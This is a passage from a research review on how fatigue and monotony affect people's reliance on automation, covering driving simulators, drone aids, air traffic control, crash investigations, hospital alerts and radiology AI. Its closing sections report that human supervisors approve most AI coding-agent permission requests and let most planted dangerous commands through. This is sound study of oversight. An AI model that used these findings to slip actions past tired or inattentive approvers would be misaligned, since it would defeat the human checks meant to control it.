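In all three experiments, participants could compare the aid's output with other evidence. When people cannot check advice, sleep loss may make them rely on it more. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016) asked 96 students to estimate flight distances between European cities. Forty-six had stayed awake for 24 hours and 50 had slept normally. On each of 30 trials, students made an estimate, saw an adviser's estimate and then gave a final answer.

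The experimenters said the advice came from two earlier participants, one ranked 7th out of 100 for accuracy and the other 52nd. The better adviser's estimates were off by 16% on average and the mediocre adviser's by 55%. The researchers measured reliance by weight of advice, which runs from 0 (advice ignored) to 1 (advice fully adopted).

| Average weight given to advice | Slept normally | Awake 24 hours |
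|---|---|---|
| Better adviser | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Mediocre adviser | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Chance could explain the difference for the better adviser but not for the mediocre one (d = 0.78). This looks like over-reliance, because the sleep-deprived students gave more weight to an adviser whose estimates were often poor. But their own estimates were poor too, with an average error of 52%, compared with 46% among students who had slept. If a student's errors are unrelated to the adviser's and neither tends to guess too high or too low, this formula gives a rough idea of how much weight the advice deserves:

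best weight = own error² ÷ (own error² + adviser's error²)

Under this rule, a sleep-deprived student should give the mediocre adviser's advice a weight of 52² ÷ (52² + 55²), or about 0.47, and a student who had slept should give it 0.41. Both groups gave it less weight than they should have, but the sleep-deprived students came closer.

The actual gains are less clear. The better adviser brought sleep-deprived students' final error down to about 23%, the same as for students who had slept. The mediocre adviser reduced error by 4.7 percentage points among sleep-deprived students and by 8.3 among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving the advice extra weight therefore brought no visible benefit. The assumptions behind the formula may not hold, or the sleep-deprived students may have followed the mediocre adviser on the wrong trials.

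Häusser and colleagues suggest that sleep-deprived people take more advice because they are less confident in their own judgment or more open to social influence, but they measured neither. Lower confidence could make people rely on machines as well, whereas social influence may depend on having a human adviser.

No replication seems to have been published. *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue* describes a loosely related experiment in which sleep-deprived people were less likely to buy an unattractive refrigerator with a favourable review. They may have judged by appearance and ignored the review, in which case sleep loss does not always make people follow advice.

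The experiments by Häusser's and Reichenbach's teams may still reflect the same response to sleep loss, in which people doubt their own judgment and look for help elsewhere. If so, sleep-deprived people would verify more when the evidence is easy to check and rely more on advice when they can't check it. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. A better test would give sleep-deprived people the same aid with and without access to the evidence.

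### Does fatigue lower trust in automation?

Smith's experiment is weak evidence that fatigue lowers trust, and a small US Army experiment suggests that the effect may depend on how accurate the automation is. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021), 22 drone operators used a target-identification system that was either 90% or 70% accurate. The most fatigued operators trusted the more accurate system more than less fatigued operators did, and trusted the less accurate system less. If this result is correct, fatigue did not make the operators trust automation indiscriminately.

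However, the researchers measured fatigue with a questionnaire and did not keep anyone awake. They also divided the operators into six groups, by two levels of accuracy and three of fatigue, with fewer than four people per group on average. The fatigue result was a secondary finding from a trial run, which was meant to show that the two accuracy levels would produce different levels of trust but failed to do so.

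A study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, *Quantifying and Developing Countermeasures for the Effect of Fatigue-Related Stressors*, could have provided better evidence. It ran from April 2016 to May 2018 with 22 participants, who worked on simulated robotic missions six times over 72 hours, once before losing sleep, four times during sleep deprivation and once afterwards. The robotics company TRACLabs says in *Automation Countermeasures for Fatigue* that the operators supervised a simulated Robonaut 2, NASA's humanoid robot. The company was also developing automation that would adapt to help tired operators.

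The study's full title includes "Automation Use and Trust", and according to its summary, the study would investigate how trust relates to appropriate use. But all three outcomes in MedPath's copy of the registry record measure performance: resources used, time taken and tasks completed. The record contains no results, and the researchers do not appear to have published any on trust. The study's design would have shown whether trust recovered after people slept. Smith's experiment could not show this because it ended with the session in which participants were most tired.

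### One night in the laboratory and years of night shifts

The life-support experiments show that tired people can check an automated aid more, but both teams had told participants to check it. That instruction can't explain the difference between day and night, since everyone received it, but it may have made checking part of participants' main goal, which tired people tend to protect. Night workers who have gone months without a reminder to check may not treat checking as part of their main goal.

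Experience with a reliable aid could have a similar effect. The Berlin students saw 36 correct diagnoses before the first wrong one, whereas someone who works with a good aid for years may see thousands. Even within a few hours, the seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis during the day had begun to check less. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether students who were careful at night would have stayed careful after many such nights.

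The Berlin students also had to deal with faults unusually often, six in every 40-minute aided block, which may have kept them alert. An operator who waits all night for a single fault has more time to become drowsy and less practice at diagnosis.

Regular short sleep may also affect people differently from one night without any. Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues (2018), in *Strategy Development Pilot Study of Sleep-Restricted Operators Using Small Satellites with Displays*, note that several short nights can impair thinking about as much as total sleep deprivation, and that people's sense of their own sleepiness does not match the decline in their performance. The Berlin students must have known they had been up all night. If knowing this made them cautious, a nurse who has slept five hours a night for a month might be just as impaired but see no need for extra care.

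Reichenbach and colleagues suggested that the students may have been cautious because people take fewer risks after sleep deprivation. This tendency may not last in people who are short of sleep all the time. The review *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* describes a study in which people who regularly chose to sleep too little made riskier decisions than normal sleepers, though they may have been greater risk-takers to begin with.

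In Schneider's own experiment, eight people steered two small satellites around simulated debris, once after three nights of sufficient sleep and once after three nights with 3.5 to 4.5 hours in bed. The four who were well rested for the first test were short of sleep for the second, yet in the second test they avoided a collision for longer than the other four, an average of 56 seconds compared with 43. They had also made better use of a display that predicted the satellites' movements. Losing sleep while learning a system may therefore do lasting harm to the way people use it. But with only four people in each order, a larger experiment is needed before relying on this finding.

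Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate the difficulties of night work. Smith's operators had no caffeine, and the Berlin students had never supervised a real life-support system. Experienced staff may recognise a wrong diagnosis sooner and know how to pace themselves through a shift. Smith and colleagues believe that such expertise helped their operators find targets after a night awake. It is less certain that expertise also helps people reject an aid's wrong advice, since the operators accepted about a quarter of the wrong cues even when alert.

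## Experiments on monotony and time on task

Doing a dull job for long enough can also tire people who haven't lost any sleep. *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving* comes closest to supporting the claim that fatigue causes over-reliance. In that experiment, drivers who started out tired used automation more. In a later experiment with simulated drones, people followed an automated aid less as the session went on.

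### Tired drivers who switched the automation on

Two groups of drivers completed a monotonous 35-minute simulated drive. One group could switch on full automation whenever they liked, while the other had to drive by hand. In the last five minutes, automation was unavailable and drivers had to respond to an emergency. Matthews adds, in slides covering this experiment (*Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*), that the automation ran for five minutes at a time and that 44 drivers used it while 49 did not.

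Automation did not relieve the drivers' fatigue, and using it increased their distress, especially among those who tire easily while driving. In the emergency, drivers who had the option of automation began to steer later than drivers who did not.

Tired drivers' greater use of the automation does not by itself show over-reliance. Handing over control is a good decision when the automation steers better than the drowsy driver. Drivers may also have switched it on because they doubted their own driving, wanted to save effort or were bored, and the record of use would be the same in each case.

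The experimenters compared drivers who arrived fatigued with drivers who did not, rather than making anyone tired before the drive, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they enjoy driving. The published abstract explicitly reports that fatigued drivers used automation more. One of Matthews's slides reads as if the more engaged drivers did, but it is probably just loosely worded.

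The link between automation and distress has a similar weakness, because drivers chose whether to use the automation. Those who used it may have become more distressed even without it.

The slower steering is better evidence of cause and effect, because the experimenters decided who could use the automation. But the delay is an average for the whole group of 93 drivers, and only 44 of them used it. If only those 44 were slower, their average delay would be about twice the group's (93 ÷ 44 = 2.1), so a group delay of 0.2 seconds would mean about 0.4 seconds among users. Alternatively, the experimenters suggest that having to decide whether to switch on the automation may have distracted everyone. Either explanation could be true even if the slow drivers were not the tired ones and did not trust the automation.

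### How automation tires a rested driver

Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2010) had already concluded, in *Simulator Methodologies for Investigating Fatigue and Stress in the Automated Vehicle*, that giving drivers a choice over automation does not seem to protect them from passive fatigue. The experimenters had hoped that choice would help, because drivers who control the automation might manage their fatigue better than drivers who have automation imposed on them.

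The clearest evidence that automation causes this state comes from Saxby and colleagues, who found that drivers became overloaded in simulated wind gusts and disengaged under full automation. Their second experiment tested whether these effects mattered for safety. In it, 168 students drove for 10 or 30 minutes in wind, in normal conditions or with full automation. They all then drove manually without wind for four minutes. About two and a half minutes into this manual drive, a parked van pulled out in front of them.

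Drivers who had been watching the automation took an average of 1.38 seconds to brake, compared with 1.22 seconds after normal driving and 1.16 seconds after driving in the wind. At 80 kilometres an hour, a car travels about three and a half metres in the extra 0.16 seconds over normal driving. After watching the automation, drivers also took 1.02 seconds to start steering, compared with 0.65 seconds after driving in the wind. Most drivers in the experiment hit the van, including all 28 who had spent 30 minutes with the automation.

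Before the van appeared, these drivers held their lane position more steadily than those who drove in the wind, so an observer judging alertness by steady steering would have thought they were doing well.

These drivers did not seem to have given up on the task. On a questionnaire about coping, they reported as much focus on driving as the normal drivers did and no more avoidance, which counts against the idea that they had deliberately lowered their standards to save effort. They had found the drive less challenging in the first experiment. Saxby and colleagues suspect that people struggle to keep a goal in mind when nothing in the task reminds them of it. The researchers also think that drivers may have unintentionally put too little effort into an undemanding task, but they call this explanation tentative because they did not vary how demanding the final stretch was.

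These drivers also had no choice about using the automation, so their slow reactions cannot reflect a decision to rely on it. A supervisor can therefore react late because of monotony alone, even if she trusts the machine exactly as much as she should.

A later experiment raises doubts about whether the drivers need to feel more tired. In *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023), 180 students completed a 45-minute drive. For the first 40 minutes, they either drove by hand, used automated speed control or used full automation. They all drove by hand for the last five minutes, and a van pulled out two minutes into this period.

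| First 40 minutes | Drivers who failed to brake for the van |
|---|---|
| By hand | 3 of 60 |
| Automated speed | 10 of 60 |
| Automated speed and steering | 13 of 60 |

Drivers who braked also took longer to do so after either kind of automation. This comparison excludes the 26 drivers who never braked, so it probably understates the effect. However, similar numbers of drivers hit the van in each condition (118 in total), so the experiment does not show that automation caused more crashes.

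Tiredness rose sharply during the drive, by about the same amount in all three conditions. Automation affected only muscular fatigue, which was lower when drivers did not have to steer. Automation thus made drivers slower without making them feel more tired than manual driving. The experimenters think that fatigue builds up faster with automation but levels off at a similar point, and that the manual drivers had caught up by the end of the 45 minutes. The drivers also filled in the final questionnaire after five minutes of manual driving and a collision or near-collision, which may have woken some of them up.

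### Lost sleep and automation in the same experiment

Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019), in *Asleep at the automated wheel*, combined monotony with sleep loss. They asked half of their 60 drivers to sleep for no more than five hours and tested them between 8 p.m. and midnight. The other half slept normally, averaging nearly eight hours, and drove during the day. On a simulated motorway, some drivers in each group drove by hand and others used automation that could overtake and follow speed limits.

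Every five minutes, trained observers rated how sleepy the drivers looked, based on signs such as slow blinks, yawns and nodding heads. *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, a conference report on the same experiment by Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, gives the average ratings on a scale where 1.5 means light fatigue and 3.3 means intermediate fatigue.

| Average rating after 20 minutes | Driving by hand | Automated driving |
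|---|---|---|
| Slept normally | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Slept about five hours | 1.1 | 3.7 |

After 20 minutes, automation had increased drivers' apparent sleepiness more than losing three hours of sleep had. Automation added 1.6 points to the sleepiness scores of drivers who had slept normally and 2.6 points to the scores of those who had not. Sleep loss added 0.4 points when people drove manually and 1.4 when the car was automated. Several people in the automated car closed their eyes for long periods, and some fell asleep.

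Drivers who had slept badly dropped out of the ratings once they reached intermediate fatigue, so their groups' average ratings may be too low. They also drove in the evening, while the others drove by day, so the results mix the effects of lost sleep and time of day. The observers could presumably see who was steering and may have expected those who weren't to nod off. But *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Association for Psychological Science, 2018) reports that the drivers' own ratings of their sleepiness matched the observers' well.

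That summary is also the source of the often repeated claim that people become moderately fatigued after 20 minutes of automated driving but only after 45 to 50 minutes of manual driving. Those times come from this experiment, but they apply only to the drivers who were short of sleep, and are the times by which half of them had reached that level. The conference report gives the two times as 25 and about 40 minutes, so the gap is about half as long as in the summary.

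Among drivers who had slept normally, those using automation reached intermediate fatigue after about 35 minutes, while those driving by hand did not reach it in nearly an hour. This effect is much larger than in the 2023 experiment, where manual drivers became just as tired as those using automation. The difference between the experiments may be partly because the 2023 drive passed through changing scenery and its automation displayed a failure signal about every ten minutes, which drivers had to clear.

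When the automated car asked drivers to take over, sleep-deprived drivers took 3.2 seconds on average to switch the automation off, compared with 2.4 seconds for the others. The difference was only marginally significant, and most of it came from about 30% of the sleep-deprived drivers. An average delay of 0.8 seconds can therefore result from a minority reacting very late while most drivers react normally.

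Drivers coming out of automation also took longer to look at the speed display than manual drivers (12.2 seconds versus 10.4). They were more likely to stay behind a braking vehicle than to overtake it, possibly because they did not know what was in the next lane, or because they were being cautious after just taking the wheel.

### A loop between fatigue and automation

If tired people choose automation and automation makes people more tired, the two effects could reinforce each other. Matthews raises this possibility ("vicious cycle?") on his slides.

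The strength of such a loop would depend on how much fatigue increases use of the automation and how much that use increases fatigue. Suppose drivers rate their fatigue from 0 to 100 and decide every five minutes whether to use the automation. Each extra point of fatigue makes a driver one percentage point more likely to use it, and five minutes of automation adds five points more fatigue than five minutes of driving by hand. If one driver starts 10 points more tired than another, she is 10 percentage points more likely to use the automation, so by the next decision the gap in fatigue has grown by an average of 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 points, to 10.5. After 30 minutes, the average gap is about 13.4 points.

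With these numbers the loop is slow, and most of the gap between the drivers after half an hour was there at the start. If automation adds no more fatigue than manual driving, as in the 2023 experiment, the gap stays at 10 points and there is no loop, even if tired drivers strongly prefer automation.

The evidence for the two links also comes from different drivers. In the 2012 experiment, fatigue before the drive was associated with more use of automation. But drivers rated their fatigue only before and after the drive, so the ratings cannot show whether a driver became more tired after using automation once and therefore used it again. Distress clearly rose among drivers who used automation, while their fatigue did not improve. Saxby's and Vogelpohl's teams showed that automation can cause fatigue, but their drivers did not choose when to use it.

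To test the loop, experimenters would have to measure fatigue before every decision to switch automation on. They would also have to override some of those decisions at random, so that some drivers who wanted automation had to keep driving manually. If the loop exists, those drivers should be less tired at the next decision, and less likely to ask for automation again, than drivers who were given it.

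Even if this loop were proven, it would concern only how often people use automation. It could still lead to over-reliance if drivers who have been using automation for longer are less able to notice when it goes wrong.

### Two hours with four drones

Matthews also describes simulated drone missions in which operators followed the automation's recommendations less over time. In one such experiment, 131 students each supervised four drones for two hours, with little to do. In the harder of two image tasks, an aid marked tanks as enemies and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The two types of tank looked much alike, and students had 20 seconds to confirm or change the recommendation. In the easier task, they counted diamonds among other green shapes and could accept or correct the aid's count.

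The aid was right 86.7% of the time for about half of the students and 60% of the time for the rest. Both groups became much less engaged over the two hours. The experimenters measured dependence on the aid as the share of its recommendations that students confirmed. They expected this share to rise because tired people would want to save effort.

| Harder task | Aid right 86.7% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
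|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fell mainly between 60 and 90 minutes, then recovered | Fell further and for longer, then recovered in the last 15 minutes |
| Dependence on the aid | Fell over time | Fell more steeply |

In the easier task, dependence showed no clear trend over time, and accuracy mostly did not decline in the second hour. In the harder task, students tended to over-rely on the aid at first, agreeing with it too often relative to how often it was right, and to under-rely on it by the end, agreeing too seldom.

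Agreement can also fall when people simply make more mistakes. Suppose a student judges every image by herself and ignores the aid. If she is right 90% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, she will agree with the better aid whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.867 × 0.90 + 0.133 × 0.10 = 79%

If tiredness lowers her own accuracy to 70%, the same calculation puts her agreement with the aid at 65%, a drop of about 14 percentage points, although she ignored the aid in both cases. With the poorer aid, her agreement would drop only from 58% to 54%. The students' agreement instead fell more steeply with the poorer aid, so mistakes alone do not explain the result.

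The experimenters suggest that judging the aid's advice is a task in itself, and that tired students saved effort by dropping that task. Students also left more images unprocessed after about 45 minutes, which fits this explanation. But they did not confirm every recommendation unread, which would have saved even more effort. Students with the poorer aid may instead have learned how often it was wrong, in which case relying on it less was partly sensible. This explanation is weaker for the students whose aid was right nearly nine times in ten.

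Fatigue may not be the cause either. How engaged or distressed students felt did not predict how much they depended on the aid in the second hour. Accuracy also recovered in the last 15 minutes, when students could see on the map that the mission was nearly over. This recovery suggests that much of the decline came from lost motivation, which can return quickly, whereas lost sleep takes longer to make up.

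The drone and driving results are compatible because the two kinds of automation affected the operator's work differently. A driver who switches on full automation no longer has to steer, but the students in the drone study still had to open each image and respond to it, with or without the aid's advice. Tired people may use automation more when it removes work and less when it gives them something else to consider.

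### Missed conflicts in air traffic control

To find out whether fatigue does harm by making people trust automation too much, researchers need to measure fatigue and trust before the automation fails. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues did this with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025).

The students guided aircraft through a sector and had to keep them from coming too close to each other, which is called a conflict. Half had automation that resolved conflicts by itself. The other half had a simpler version that highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the student to judge whether they would conflict. Each student worked for three 30-minute periods, with 30 conflicts in total. The automation missed six of them, which the students had to notice and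 resolve without help.

Every three minutes, the task paused and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. For each missed conflict, Griffiths and colleagues compared the average of the student's last two ratings with that student's average over the session. This removes lasting differences between people, such as a habit of giving high ratings.

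| One-point rise above the student's own average | Chance of resolving a missed conflict |
|---|---|
| Workload | 1.75 times less likely |
| Fatigue | 1.40 times less likely |
| Trust in the automation | 1.36 times more likely |
| Engagement | No clear change |

These figures come from a logistic model, so they describe changes in odds. Suppose a student usually resolves 80% of missed conflicts, which is odds of 4 to 1. If her fatigue rises by one point, the odds fall to 4 ÷ 1.40 = 2.86 to 1, or a 74% chance. If instead her trust rises by one point, the odds increase to 4 × 1.36 = 5.44 to 1, or about 84%.

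Higher trust went with fewer missed conflicts, so fatigue does not seem to have made students miss conflicts by raising their trust too far. It may instead have left them less able to search the display for conflicts that the automation had not flagged. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may have been a sign that students had learned to predict what the automation would do, including where it might fail.

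Griffiths and colleagues did not fully separate fatigue from trust, though, because they put each rating into its own model. If students trusted the automation less whenever they felt tired, the results for fatigue and trust could reflect the same change. A model with both ratings would show whether trust still mattered among equally tired students. The experimenters also did not control how tired or trusting the students were, so something else, such as a run of difficult traffic, may have both changed the ratings and caused the misses.

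When the team analysed the two kinds of automation separately, fatigue and trust predicted missed conflicts with the simpler version (the figures were 1.71 and 1.54) but not with the version that resolved conflicts by itself. This does not establish that the two versions differ, since a model that allowed for a difference fitted no better than one that did not. But the evidence is weakest for the automation that leaves operators least to do, which is where people worry most about over-trust.

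An earlier experiment by the same team, published in 2022, found a pattern closer to over-trust. When students' trust rose in automation that resolved conflicts by itself, they tended to respond more slowly to conflicts the automation missed. When their fatigue rose, they tended to respond faster, but only if they were less tired than the average student. Neither result appeared in the 2025 experiment. The direction of trust's effect is therefore uncertain, and Griffiths and colleagues call for more research, including experiments with experts.

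The type of automation had a clearer effect. Students whose automation resolved conflicts by itself trusted it more than the other group did. They took about 12 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts it missed, though they resolved about as many. Much as in the 2023 driving experiment, they were slower to return to manual control but did not report more fatigue.

### Trust and sleepiness in the same drivers

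*(Over)Trust in Automated Driving* (2019) reports an experiment in which thirty people in two age groups rode for 45 minutes on a test track in a partly automated car that a driver has to supervise throughout. They rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale during the ride and their trust before and after it.

Trust rose over the ride, and the people who trusted the car more were drowsier. The experimenters had set out to test whether trust makes people drowsy. Someone who believes the car will cope can relax, and on a monotonous track will soon become sleepier than a nervous supervisor. The result is also consistent with the claim that fatigue makes people trust automation too much. Alternatively, people who dozed off and came to no harm may have given the car a higher rating afterwards.

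The timing of the ratings could help tell these explanations apart. If trust before the ride predicts sleepiness during it, the sleepiness cannot have caused that trust. If sleepiness during the ride predicts a rise in trust from before to after, the third explanation becomes more likely. With only 30 people, though, either test could easily miss a real effect.

High trust combined with drowsiness does not by itself show over-reliance, because the car may have deserved the trust. People who trusted it may have watched the road less than a partly automated car requires, but the ratings do not measure this. The results also differ from those of Smith's sonar operators, whose trust fell as they became sleepier. Those operators saw their aid make dozens of mistakes overnight, whereas a passenger on a test track who sees nothing go wrong has little reason to lose trust, even if she is very tired.

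## Evidence from roads, hospitals and people supervising AI agents

In the experiments on fatigue, people used an automated agent for a few sessions at most. Drivers, doctors and programmers use one at work for months or years, and their mistakes can injure people or destroy files. Researchers have found that many of these people pay less attention to the agent over time, but few of the researchers also measured fatigue. Hospital staff who stop paying attention also usually ignore the agent instead of following it.

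### Drivers over several weeks

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) followed ten volunteers driving a Volvo S90. The car had adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and the distance to the car ahead, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car in its lane. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling electronics or had taken their hands off the wheel.

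Reagan works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group. According to its summary of the trial, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. By then, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

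Tiredness is an unlikely explanation for this change. A driver who is drowsy at the end of one trip can be alert at the start of the next, and the volunteers had no obvious reason to be more tired in the fourth week than in the first. They had probably learned that the car usually stayed in its lane.

The change did not appear in every group. IIHS researchers later compared three groups of about ten Volvo drivers and found that the third was about as likely to do other things while using Pilot Assist in the first two weeks as in the last two (IIHS, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*). These drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time they used it, so some people apparently need little experience with automation before they stop watching the road.

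None of these figures includes a measure of fatigue. The AAA Foundation, a US road-safety charity, collected more kinds of data for *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, which followed 30 people new to partial automation through several weeks of driving on real roads. According to an online summary with the same title, the researchers assessed fatigue, fidgeting, workload and side tasks, among other things. In their first session, drivers paid more attention to the road with automation than without it. That fits the Volvo result, since people new to a system have reason to watch it.

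### Crash investigations

Investigators can sometimes reconstruct what a driver was looking at just before a crash, but they have more difficulty establishing how tired the driver was. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two crashes from early 2024 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In both, a Ford using the company's BlueCruise system hit a stationary vehicle at over 70 miles an hour, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

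The first crash happened in San Antonio at 9:48 p.m., about half an hour into the driver's journey. He had a clear view of the stopped car for about 12 seconds. In the 30 seconds before the crash, the Ford warned him twice to look at the road. In the last five seconds, he looked ahead for about one second in total and spent most of the rest looking at the central screen. He later said he had been looking for directions to a charging station.

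The NTSB found "no evidence suggesting driver fatigue" and attributed the driver's disengagement to "overreliance on and complacency with the vehicle's automation". It based this on his glances, the two warnings and evidence that he understood the system's limits. He had driven the car more than 11,000 miles.

Passive fatigue is difficult to rule out after a crash because investigators can't test for it as they can for alcohol. In Vogelpohl and colleagues' simulator experiment, even rested drivers looked tired after 20 minutes of automation. But a driver who keeps glancing at a screen for directions seems distracted rather than drowsy.

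The other crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. She was driving at about 72 miles an hour in a 45 zone. A camera image showed her facing forward and holding what looked like a phone. The NTSB concluded that she failed to respond because of "impairment from substance use", speeding, and disengagement likely due to her phone and overreliance on the automation.

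The NTSB neither listed fatigue among these causes nor ruled it out. The driver may well have been sleepy at that hour. The evidence for complacency is weaker than in San Antonio, because the investigators could not interview her and did not know how much experience she had with BlueCruise. They inferred complacency partly from how she held the phone, which let her avoid the car's warnings.

In *Partial Automation Investigations*, the NTSB lists these two crashes and four earlier ones, from 2016 to 2019. It lists overreliance as an issue in all six crashes and fatigue in none. In the 2016 crash, in Williston, Florida, the driver used the automation for 37 minutes, and the car detected his hands turning the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

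The pattern supports the idea that people come to rely too much on automation even when they aren't tired, but it can't show how much fatigue adds to the danger. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many equally tired and inattentive drivers used the same systems without crashing.

### Why hospital staff dismiss alerts

Hospital software warns doctors and nurses about problems such as drug allergies and harmful combinations of medicines, and staff can override the warnings. When they do so increasingly often, people often call it alert fatigue, which *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* defines as "declining physician responsiveness to a particular type of alert" after repeated exposure. By this definition, a well-rested doctor can have alert fatigue at the start of a shift.

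When the dismissed warnings are correct, alert fatigue leads to under-reliance, not over-reliance.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Staff may be overloaded by too much work and by having to pick out useful alerts from useless ones, or they may be desensitised by seeing the same alert too often. Staff should respond better on a quiet ward if the cause is overload, but a quiet ward would not help much if it is desensitisation.

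Long-term records are consistent with desensitisation. In a study of two large medical centres, described in the review of allergy alerts, doctors overrode 83.3% of these alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* followed all the doctors at one hospital for 18 months and found that overrides increased most among those who received the most alerts. But doctors who receive many alerts may also have more work, so overload could explain part of the difference. Overrides also rose more among trainees than among senior staff, and the records do not show whether trainees were more tired.

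*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* analysed 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, where stress and time pressure are common. Doctors overrode 63.8% of them.

| Alerts in the emergency department | Overridden |
|---|---|
| Most severely ill patients | 57.1% |
| Least severely ill patients | 68.6% |
| Senior doctors | 55.9% |
| Residents (doctors in training) | 64.2% |

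Doctors overrode fewer alerts for the sickest patients, the opposite of what we would expect if urgency simply made them ignore the software. They may have been more careful when more was at stake, or the alerts for those patients may have been more useful. The study measured neither stress nor fatigue.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues that comes closer to measuring both fatigue and reliance. According to the review, nurses who received more than 20 alerts in a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10, and they overrode more alerts. Part of the evidence was self-reported, and a busy shift probably brings both more alerts and more work.

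Interviews suggest why staff dismiss alerts so quickly. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart to do something else. They also mentioned time pressure and too much information. Some said they felt no fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them altogether.

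An override rate therefore doesn't measure tiredness, or even error. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also notes that clinicians may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because they have a good medical reason.

### Hospital staff and AI advice

A direct test of the claim about fatigue would compare how often doctors accept wrong AI advice at different hours of a shift. Such studies are hard to find. *Fatigue in radiology*, a 2019 review, found good evidence that fatigue affects error rates in medicine and called for research into how AI might change that effect.

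Studies of AI in breast screening address related questions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read scans the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds to read those it had left unclassified. The shorter time could mean that they trusted the tag and looked less carefully. But the researchers could not measure reading times without AI, and scans tagged as normal may be easier to read.

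Less careful reading might also have been reasonable. The AI tagged 56.7% of scans as normal. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read those scans and they had all counted as normal, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group.

Radiologists can still rely far too much on AI advice when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

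In practice, an AI that was wrong this often would probably lose its users' trust. The experiment also did not compare tired radiologists with rested ones. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion at five in the morning might have accepted it at noon too, so a hospital that reviewed only its night-time errors could easily mistake ordinary automation bias for an effect of fatigue.

*Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, a national survey, found that radiologists who used AI had higher odds of burnout, and that the odds rose with the amount of use. Because the survey took place at one point in time, it can't show whether the burnout or the AI use came first. Overworked departments may have been quicker to adopt AI. Burnout also develops over months, and the survey did not test whether burnt-out radiologists accepted more of the AI's advice.

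### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

Programmers who supervise AI agents must often decide whether to let the agent act. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. For most of its history, it asked for permission before each of these actions unless the user had changed the settings. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written by Anthropic's engineers, says these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Like alert fatigue, this is a reaction to repetition and can affect users who are not tired.

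According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%.

Neither figure shows whether people are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A user who reads every request and judges each correctly refuses the 30 harmful ones and approves the other 97%. A user who refuses 30 at random without reading any also approves 97%, but on average only about one of those refusals stops a harmful request (30 × 0.03 = 0.9).

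To tell these two users apart, researchers need requests known to be harmful. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that only 13.6% of testers (about 143) refused it. If testers had refused at random, at the 3% rate implied by Anthropic's usage figures, about 32 would have refused. Some testers therefore noticed the danger, but more than 900 let the command through.

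This is strong evidence of over-reliance, because the right answer was known. But the testers were doing paid work for a study and may have cared less about damage than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also used the result to support changing its own product so that software, rather than the user, would screen most actions. The result would be more convincing if an independent group repeated it.

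The testers also became worse at spotting the command as requests piled up, refusing it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, according to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026). This result looks the most like fatigue of any in the data on AI agents, but a tester who has answered 50 requests has also worked for longer, has seen more harmless requests and may be someone who clicks quickly. An experiment could separate the effects of time and repetition by showing some people 50 requests in 20 minutes and others the same 50 over three hours.

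### What changes with experience

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) analysed how people's supervision of Claude Code differs with experience. It used its own usage logs, which record what people did but not how tired they were.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking | About 20% | Over 40% |
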